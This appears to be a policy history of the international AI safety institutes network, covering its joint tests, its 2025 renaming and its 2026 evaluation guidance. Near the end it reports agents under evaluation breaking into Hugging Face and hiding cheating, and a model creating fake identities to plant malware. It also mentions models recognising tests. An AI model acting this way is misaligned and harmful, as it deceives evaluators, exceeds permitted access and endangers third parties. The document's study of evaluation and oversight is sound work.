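The official participant lists differ mainly in whether they include the United States. The US institute co-led the pilot, but its only recorded contribution to the second exercise was to the cybersecurity analysis, credited in the February summary. Vij and colleagues cover only the language tests, so they list nine participants without the US. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the same exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), names the same nine. Seah and colleagues also list nine participants in the third exercise, again without the US.

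However, Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, which announces both reports, refers to ten participating countries. Ten is correct for the second exercise if one includes the American contribution and counts the EU as a country, but it is one too many for the third. The Japanese institute may have given the Network's total membership instead.

Adan and colleagues conclude that the US did not take part in the third exercise, although the institutes ran a version of Cybench that the US centre, by then called CAISI, had made available online. The reports give no reason for the US absence. The US remained a member of the Network.

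Japan's role in the third exercise is also slightly unclear. The Australian page on the exercise lists Japan as a leader alongside Singapore and the UK, but Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and the UK. The Australians may have carried Japan's name over from the second exercise.

Adan and colleagues focus more on who controlled the tests. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Kenya gained influence between the second and third exercises by writing its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the grading guides. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. According to the paper, Kenya has an AI safety institute with a permanent team,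 so it may have more capacity than its representation by a technology envoy suggests.

They recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would help institutes learn to test on their own, but a parsing error like Singapore's becomes more likely when more institutes run the models. The members had also found in February 2025 that joint tests went faster when everyone used the same software and prompts. The cybersecurity strand of the third exercise was a reasonable compromise, because three institutes ran the models themselves but started with the same settings.

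The Network has not published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues, who included everything the Network had published by October 2026, found only these three. Two members, UK AISI and CAISI, have tested a model together since the third exercise. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The assessment came out after the administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing assessments, so the halt had at least one exception. The two institutes named the model and published findings about its hacking abilities, which the Network had avoided doing in its own cybersecurity tests.

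## The network drops "safety" from its name, December 2025

The Network's members met three times in 2025: in Paris in February, in Vancouver in July and in San Diego in December. They failed to agree on a new name in Vancouver, and in San Diego they adopted one that differed from both names proposed that summer. Observers still disagree about why. Most of the public information comes from government press releases and from interviews with one director, Kim Myung-joo of the South Korean institute.

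### Paris and an undecided chair

The members held their second meeting during the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The leaders left the Network out of their final statement, but the summit's "Trust in AI" track included it alongside the International AI Safety Report and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main published result was the summary of the second joint testing exercise. In MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), Singapore presented its testing report as joint work with Japan.

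The United States still chaired the Network, although Reuters had reported that none of the US institute's technical staff would travel to Paris. It is unclear who, if anyone, represented the chair at the meeting. In its slides, the Korea AI Safety Institute describes the Network's leadership as undecided from the Paris summit until July, and mentions the new administration in Washington and the renaming of the British institute. It also names the United States as the chair country, so the US probably kept the title while the members waited to see who would lead next.

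The gap did little visible harm. Between April and July the institutes prepared and ran their third joint exercise.

### Vancouver: a research agenda but no new name

The British and American name changes had led to speculation about the Network's future. A Network meeting was due to open on 14 July, alongside a large machine learning conference. Kim told MLex, a regulatory news service, that delegates would share results from the Network's three tracks (synthetic content, testing and risk assessment) and discuss further joint research (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*). Of the ten members, all but Kenya attended.

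On 14 July the members published the research agenda on AI-generated content that they had outlined at the launch, with Australia and Canada as its leaders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warns in it that such content, at scale, can cause direct harm, make fraud easier, and undermine trust and personal autonomy. The agenda has three priorities:

- building safeguards into AI models
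- evaluating and improving the techniques that show when content is AI-generated
- understanding the effects of AI-generated content as it spreads

The last priority goes beyond the main topics of the 2024 outline, which were labelling and preventing harmful output. It calls for social research as well as engineering. The supporters include Australia, Canada, France and the European Commission, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also hoped to attract outside researchers and funders. Australia and Canada led the agenda, so it did not depend on the US centre, whose listed tasks no longer included labelling AI-generated content.

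The name was harder to agree on. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said afterwards that the members had discussed following the British and American name changes but had not approved the proposal because some of them objected. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and the UK wanted "Security", each to match its own institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea preferred to keep the existing name, and the members put off the decision until San Diego. THE AI gets the American centre's name slightly wrong, so its details call for some caution, but Kim's account supports the general outline.

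The two governments that had done most to organise the Network therefore agreed on removing "Safety" from its name, but not on a replacement. The three opponents all had "Safety" in the names of their own institutes.

The members agreed more easily on the leadership. The UK would take over from the US after November, and THE AI reports that they elected Ilott, then director of the UK institute, as the next chair. Yoo reports that they also agreed to keep working together on safety research despite their governments' diverging policies.

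### San Diego and the announcement of 9 December

CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in the first week of December, alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Members held technical workshops and talked to researchers and companies about automated evaluations. Neither the British nor the American government named the delegations, so it is unclear whether Kenya returned.

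The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The news came out slightly early, on 8 December, when *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described a draft document about the change. The UK institute issued a statement the same day, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the UK government published a press release on 9 December.

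The British press release describes the change as a "re-focus" that reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". It says that members would "re-double" their focus on measurement and evaluation, but does not name any work they would stop. The word "safety" appears only in the old name, and "risk" and "harm" do not appear.

The new name looks like a compromise. It contains neither "Security" nor "Standards", so neither government imposed its institute's label on the others. It also leaves out "Institutes", which had never suited the EU's AI Office or Kenya's technology envoy. All ten members could support measuring AI systems accurately, whatever they thought of "safety" as a political slogan. The three governments that objected in July have not publicly explained why they accepted the change in December.

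### The coordinator's duties, term and resources

The UK government described its role as Network Coordinator only briefly. It said Britain would help to shape "rigorous approaches to scientific measurements of AI", and Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director, said it would support partners in developing practical tests. UK AISI made the most specific commitment in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, where it promised to lead the writing of more detailed best-practice documents during 2026.

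In the same post, the institute describes itself as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term. The United States had also held the chair for about a year. But the British announcement gives no end date and no procedure for choosing a successor. It also mentions no budget or staff for the role, so the UK institute presumably uses its own employees.

That may not have required much extra effort, since the new title partly recognised work the UK institute was already doing. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published three weeks before the announcement, calls the institute the only well-resourced one and notes that it was already leading or co-leading many of the Network's activities.

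The role's title also changed between the two meetings. THE AI wrote in the summer of a "next chair", but in December the UK became "coordinator". "Coordinator" sounds less senior, which suits a group without published voting rules, though the difference may be only one of tone because the American chair had no published powers. The role seems to belong to the UK institute rather than to the person the members elected, since Beaumont had replaced Ilott as the institute's head by December.

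NIST had called the US institute the "inaugural" chair in November 2024, so a handover was always likely. The British announcement lists the United States only as one of the ten members and does not mention that it had been chair.

### How London and Washington describe the Network

NIST published the American account on 13 February 2026, with the consensus list that members had drawn from the San Diego discussions. The two governments agree on the membership and the subject, but not on much else:

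| | UK government, December 2025 | NIST, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Established in November 2024" | Founded by CAISI in November 2024 |
| Former name | Given | Not given |
| San Diego meeting | No host named | Hosted by CAISI |
| Why it matters | Public trust, then adoption, innovation and jobs | Innovation, American values and countering authoritarian influence |
| Own role | Network Coordinator | Advocate for "U.S. interests" |
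| Other country's role | Member | Member |

NIST's notice credits CAISI with founding the Network, which is wrong at least about the name, because CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Agencies often use a body's current name when they write about its past, so this may be habit. But the notice also leaves out the Network's old name, so someone reading only this notice would not learn that the group had ever been about safety. It also gives CAISI too much credit, because ten members founded the Network together.

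Britain argued that trust in AI is "vital to AI adoption", and that adoption brings innovation and jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "a necessity". Kelly had made nearly the same case as head of the US institute, but she began with safety. Omitting that step leaves a gap in the argument, because good measurement can also give people sound reasons to distrust a model. The UK institute had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Accurate tests help adoption only if developers fix the problems found, or if buyers can use the results to choose a better product.

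According to NIST, CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", in line with Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. American values seem to have little bearing on how to report an error margin, but values matter more in choosing what to measure, for instance when CAISI tests Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The other members have not adopted these aims as a common purpose, and eight of them had signed the Paris summit statement alongside China.

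The two accounts are easier to reconcile in practice. NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected much of CAISI's work, including a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. The UK was to coordinate the writing of the Network's guidance, so an American draft could become the basis of a text that the UK edited and ten members approved. Each government could then describe the result at home in its own terms.

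### A narrowing to measurement

One explanation, which takes the announcement at face value, is that the members kept what they did well and dropped the rest. UK AISI wrote that the Network had "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation". By then the members had published three joint exercises, and testing was only one of their three original tracks. The new name fits testing closely, covers risk assessment only in part, and has no obvious place for synthetic content.

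The work was also narrowing before the name changed. The Korea AI Safety Institute's slides list harmful content, bias, cybersecurity and agents among the candidate topics for the third exercise, but the final tests covered data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain had excluded bias from its institute's work in February, though there is no evidence that this determined the choice of topics.

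Some commentators accept this explanation. Werner writes that countries had increasingly emphasised standardised testing as AI systems became more capable. CADE, a digital policy project, describes a change "in mandate and name" in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". CADE is probably right that the network moved towards measurement and evaluation, but wrong that it had focused on safety frameworks before, because the members had never made them a priority.

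The Network has good reason to concentrate on measurement. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the renamed Network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. She wants it to work with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI so that more countries can influence what the institutes measure.

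*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, is more critical of such changes. It groups the renaming of the British and American institutes with the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" and "Impact". It argues that each change had its own cause, but that together they made pre-release checks for catastrophic risks a less prominent public aim. The paper does not discuss the Network's new name, which would fit the pattern. However, the Network had never tested an unreleased model, so its members had no such work to abandon.

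The lack of new joint tests is a bigger problem for the official explanation. Governments that "re-double" their focus on evaluation might be expected to run more evaluations together, but Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. The members instead wrote guidance on how others should test. This is still measurement science, and probably cheaper for the smaller institutes, but it gives them less practice at testing. The members had discovered Singapore's scoring error by running the same test in three laboratories.

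The names proposed in Vancouver do not fit well either. "Security" and "Standards" were copied from national labels, and neither describes a plan to specialise in measurement. The members may well have wanted to concentrate on evaluation, but the disagreement in July was not about that.

### The price of American membership

The timing fits a political explanation better. The American administration disliked the word "safety" before it renamed the US institute. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST's consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. American officials would have found it awkward to keep attending a "Network of AI Safety Institutes" when their own government no longer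 had an institute by that name.

The German Marshall Fund lists continued American membership in the Network as one of the safety-related policies that survived the change of president. It advises Europeans to present joint projects with Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy rather than "AI safety". The Network's members took a similar approach in December 2025 when they dropped "safety" from its name. Haven had recommended much the same before Trump took office.

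If the members did make a concession, they got American participation in return. The United States had no recorded role in the third joint exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed drafts. The Network's first guidance document, from July 2026, builds on an American text, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledges.

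There is no direct evidence of a bargain, though. No government has said publicly that the United States threatened to leave, and the United States attended the Vancouver meeting under the old name. Britain also wanted to remove "Safety" and had already done so at home. American pressure may have influenced that decision too, but by July Britain was asking for the network to change its name. It seems more likely that two powerful members both wanted the word removed and eventually overcame the opposition than that the nine other members gave in to the United States.

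*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical paper on AI governance, argues that the Network has "frayed" because the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments", leaving the group's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". "Withdrew" is too strong, because the mission statement had made joint testing optional and there were no commitments to withdraw from. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with the UK institute in 2026. The criticism is fairer for the Network as a whole, given its lack of new joint tests.

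Any concession secured cooperation on methods, but not reliable access to models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Washington reversed the policy the next month. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan was confident of testing the latest models, but warned that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The dispute was about the security of American models, not the Network. Still, if the UK institute could lose access at Washington's request while coordinating the Network, less influential members could expect little protection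 from membership.

### The same work under another label

It is also possible that very little changed. The Network kept its ten members, and the December announcement came with no new mission statement to replace the one from San Francisco. Half of the members kept "Safety" in their own institutes' names. The San Diego consensus list repeats lessons from the joint exercises, such as checking transcripts for faults and testing in several languages. Dangerous capabilities also remained on the agenda. In 2026 the Canadian institute wrote for the Network about when evaluators should withhold details of tests for chemical, biological or nuclear hazards.

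The official descriptions of the Network's purpose changed more than its activities did. After the Vancouver meeting, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the mission as advancing AI safety by "helping governments and society understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems", and promised to keep suggesting ways to minimise harm. Five months later, the UK replaced the aim of reducing harm with trust and adoption, which companies selling AI could also support. Each government was writing for its own public, which may explain part of the difference, but the UK was announcing a decision by the whole Network.

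The San Diego discussions contain a smaller sign of the same change. Members and companies did not settle whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are accounts of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. In their 2024 statement on risk assessment, the members had wanted assessors to make that connection. UK AISI reports that some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk, and that public benchmarks often don't. A school maths test, for example, doesn't measure risk, but in the pilot the institutes had used one to practise for more serious tests. The renamed Network could treat measuring a model's general abilities as an end in itself.

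## What the renamed network published in 2026

In 2026 the Network published advice on how to test AI models. A short list of agreements and open questions came out on 13 February. A 20-page guide followed in July, along with posts by individual members.

### Eight agreements and five open questions

The February list, which UK AISI published for the group, came out of the San Diego meeting of December 2025. The members agreed that evaluators should:

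- decide what a test is for before designing or running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- report each test separately, including any capability elicitation
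- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- give error margins and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Most of this is good practice. The second point is the most demanding, and the members had not met it in their last two joint exercises. Separate reports matter because an average can hide a failure. For example, a model that scores 95% on arithmetic and 45% on refusing to help with fraud averages 70%.

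Members and companies left five questions open. By July, individual members had written about most of them:

| Open question in February | Member that took it up |
|---|---|
| Do tests need a "risk model", an account of how harm would occur? | European Union, at least in part |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France |
| What should they publish, and what should they withhold? | Canada |
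| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada, briefly |
| How should they test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore |

The question about risk models may be easier than the list suggests. Suppose an AI model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens. That score is weak evidence of danger if the hardest step for an attacker is growing the pathogen in a laboratory. A risk model would have made that clear, so evaluators could use one whenever they make a claim about harm. The members came close to this in their second agreement by asking evaluators to justify any claim about real-world effects and state how uncertain it is.

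The members met again at the India AI Impact Summit later in February. They had planned to compare lessons, try their methods on real cases and agree on priorities for the next phase. It is unclear what they decided. UK AISI's July account of the year's work does not mention the meeting. However, the later posts match the February questions so closely that members may have divided the questions among themselves in India.

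### A guide to automated testing

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It covers tests in which evaluators use tasks that others have written and a program or another language model grades the answers. The members started with tests of this kind because they expect new evaluators to do the same. Australia's new institute contributed to the guide, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

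In a hypothetical example of how the steps fit together, a bank wants a language model to look for security flaws in its software and hires a small testing firm to compare two candidates, P and Q.

The firm first records that it is testing to help the bank choose. It then defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability it wants to measure. Here, this might be naming the security flaw in up to 50 lines of Java code. The firm should state that this definition excludes repairing the flaw. It should also ask whether the ability has several parts, because a model could fail because it lacks knowledge of Java or of security. Finally, it considers which mistakes matter most to the client. The members' guide gives the example of a hiring tool, where an employer may care more about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through. For the bank, a missed flaw is worse than a false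 alarm.

Next, the firm surveys public benchmarks, many of which come with the testing software Inspect and Moonshot, and finds two that look suitable. One has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about security, but both models score 97%, so it doesn't show which is better. Its format also differs from the work of the bank's programmers, who won't have four answers to choose from. The other has 400 short pieces of code, each with one known flaw that the model must describe. The firm chooses the second benchmark, although it can't measure false alarms because every piece of code contains a flaw.

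At this stage, the members also recommend that the firm read some of the tasks, check whether they vary enough, and find out how well human experts do on them. The firm should consider contamination too. If P's developer trained it on this benchmark, P may reproduce memorized answers and score too high.

### Designing the test and getting the best from the model

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test. According to the guide, it should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs under control.

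To compare P and Q fairly, the firm must grade them by the same criteria, but it may give them different prompts, since a prompt that works well for P may work badly for Q. To make the test resemble real use, the firm follows the bank's plan to ask a model three times about each piece of code and accept an answer that comes up at least twice.

The firm can then adjust its prompts and settings, but it must not do this on the questions it uses for the final score. The members describe this error as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in capability elicitation. They suggest dividing a benchmark into three parts:

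| Part | Suggested size | In the bank's case | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2–5 questions | 4 | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning set | 70–80% | 296 | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% | 100 | The final score only |

The separation is needed because a prompt can score well by luck. Suppose the firm tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, on the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 87% by chance. Reporting this score would overstate the model's ability by about seven points. If the firm instead tried the winning prompt on new questions, the score would probably fall to around 80%.

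The suggested sizes leave only 100 questions for the result that the client sees. The members say in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. With only 400 questions, an even split between tuning and final testing might serve the bank better.

The firm also has to record its settings, including how much reasoning each model may do before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it. The same model can perform differently on two hosts, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, so the members recommend running each question several times.

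The models describe flaws in free text, so the firm uses a third model as a judge, with a detailed marking scheme. People must regrade a representative sample. The members also mention prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones. In its simplest form, if the judge accepts 90% of the answers, but its acceptance rate on the sample is six points higher than that of the human graders, the firm subtracts six points and widens its error margin.

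### Running the test and finding the faults

Before the full test, the firm runs a few questions to find errors. It numbers each version of its code and keeps complete logs, including the exact version of each model.

In the final test, P names 83 of the 100 flaws and Q names 87. The Canadian institute used the same two scores in a separate post published by ISED to show why evaluators should report confidence intervals. A score of 83 has a 95% interval of 74 to 89, which overlaps with the interval for 87, so Q may not be better than P.

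Comparing intervals is a rough method, because two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. P and Q answered the same questions, so the firm can compare them question by question, which is more sensitive. But that does not help here. Even if Q found every flaw that P found, plus four more, two equally good models that differed on four flaws would split four to nil, in either direction, one time in eight. The bank should choose on price or convenience, or pay for a larger test.

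The firm still has to look for faults. Suppose it reads P's 17 failures and finds that in six of them the model refused to answer because it treated the question as a request for hacking advice. With better prompts, P might have scored as high as 89 and beaten Q. In the guide, the members tell evaluators to document such problems and consider repeating the affected part of the test. But the firm should have found the refusals in the tuning set, and if it rewrites its prompts now, it will be tuning on the evaluation set. It would do better to report the 83 and mention the refusals, which the bank's staff would presumably encounter too.

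The guide's list of other common faults includes:

- cheating, in which a model finds the answers online or in a file that the testers left behind
- signs that a model has recognised the test, which may change its behaviour
- faulty hosting, which makes a model perform worse than it should

Cutting off internet access helps prevent models from cheating on tests. It is harder to deal with models recognising that they are being tested, because a model may do so without mentioning it. The members describe measuring such recognition as an open research problem.

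The paper's advice on faulty hosting is weak. It recommends that evaluators use the exploratory set, which has two to five questions, to check that results broadly match the developer's. A model with a true score of 87% would answer all four of the firm's exploratory questions correctly only 57% of the time, so one wrong answer would be little evidence of a hosting fault. The tuning set is large enough for this check.

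### What the guide leaves out

The guide does not cover:

- tests of safeguards, including attempts to get round them
- tests of AI agents, although the members think much of their advice applies to these
- tests of propensities, meaning how likely a model is to do something, such as deceive its user, as opposed to whether it can
- human uplift studies
- assessments of specialised tasks that need an expert's judgement
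- "open-world" evaluations, which set long tasks in realistic conditions
- writing new tests
- interpreting the results

The excluded subjects cover much of the UK institute's best-known work, including its red-teaming and its tests of agents. The members refer readers to other organisations' advice on agents and uplift studies, and may write about the excluded subjects later.

Starting with simple tests was defensible. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results become more variable with each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents.

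Leaving out interpretation is harder to defend, because interpretation was one of the Network's original aims. A firm that followed the guide would give the bank its two scores, but the guide would do little to help the bank decide whether either model was good enough. The members do recommend comparing a model's score with human performance, which would give the bank some help.

### The debt to an American draft

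The guide builds on *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), which NIST published for comment in early 2026. Its three aims for a protocol come from that document, and the members refer readers to it for more detail on choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing code. This supports NIST's February claim about CAISI's influence on the Network's consensus.

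The members describe their text as a complement that gives third-party evaluators more specific advice. Their main example is capability elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The three-way division of a benchmark comes from the UK institute. Several practical suggestions come from a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications. A footnote compares the guide's idea of validity with the requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

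The guide is therefore largely a collection of advice that members had already published. The Network mostly added the selection and the approval of ten governments, and that approval may persuade evaluators in countries that would be reluctant to adopt an American text. But the members relied on NIST's initial draft, so NIST's final version could still differ from the guide.

### Posts from Singapore, Canada, France and the EU

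The Singapore AI Safety Institute's post of 8 July is about testing complete systems. Where a model might invent a historical fact, a customer service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it hasn't. A good score for the model is therefore weak evidence about the product. The institute advises evaluators to use a system as its customers would, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolated from live services. For agents, it also advises comparing what the agent did with what it claimed to have done.

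Singapore also offers some of the advice on interpreting results that the guide lacks. Evaluators should first identify failures that are unacceptable however good the average is, and the developer should fix these and test again. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems, or with people doing the same job. For example, if the bank's own reviewers would have found only 70 of the 100 flaws, both P and Q look useful. The institute acknowledges that results for systems in different settings are still hard to compare.

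The Canadian post, from ISED, recommends publishing as much as possible, with three main exceptions: dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons; methods of bypassing safeguards; and test questions that developers might use for training. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a benchmark. This conflicts with the February agreement that others should be able to repeat a test.

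ISED proposes sharing different amounts of information with the public, developers and trusted institutions. It suggests that the Network's members could receive details of successful attacks on safeguards and hold secret test questions. This would give the Network a useful role that independent researchers can't easily fill, but the post does not set out a procedure for it.

France's institute wrote about testing with limited resources. UK AISI summarises its advice as starting with the decision a test should inform and asking which results would change that decision. For example, a bank that intends to buy a product whatever the results should not pay for a test. Evaluators should begin with light tests and run deeper ones only where the light tests find something.

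ISED also refers to a post from the Safety Unit of the EU's AI Office about the risks or opportunities that evaluators test a model for. UK AISI's July summary omits this post. The AI Office had already worked on a related problem with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked how evaluations can provide useful information about risk "without imposing excessive burden", according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). In the EU this is partly a legal question, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks. The guide cites the paper for evaluators with little money.

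None of this does much to make evaluators independent. NPR found that outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. ISED wants them to disclose their relationship with the developer, but the guide sets no standard of independence. The AI Office is going further by asking experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice. An evaluator that follows the Network's guide closely might still not qualify in Europe.

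### Agents become the next subject

The Network's members met in Seoul in July, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society groups joined them to discuss testing tools and the difficulties of evaluating agents. In its post about the meeting, UK AISI wrote that the next guidance would pay "particular attention" to agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute mentions an earlier bilateral exercise on agents with South Korea.

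That summer's incidents made the work more urgent. OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some hid their attempts to cheat. The Network's guide warns evaluators about cheating and tells them to isolate their tests, but its examples are much less serious, such as a model looking up answers online.

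Two of the Network's members experienced the problem directly. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to try to get malware into a real software project. Agents also appear to have tried unsuccessfully to hack a Canadian government website.

Other groups issued joint responses. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a report on the Hugging Face incident by 40 experts convened by the United Nations. The experts concluded that stopping the agents in this case did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. In October about 400 scientists called for an international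 body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

There is no public sign that the Network responded jointly or issued any new guidance on agents after July. Disagreement among its members may be part of the reason. The US government had just chosen voluntary commitments by companies, while the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. But the members could have avoided that dispute by addressing only how to contain an agent during a test. That is a question of evaluation method, which all ten governments had agreed to work on.

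The proposed register also resembles the incident monitoring that the members left out of their mission statement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited AI safety institutes to work with the UN panel, as Finlay had proposed in July. The Network does not appear to have replied as a group.

It is also unclear who will coordinate the Network's work on agents in 2027.
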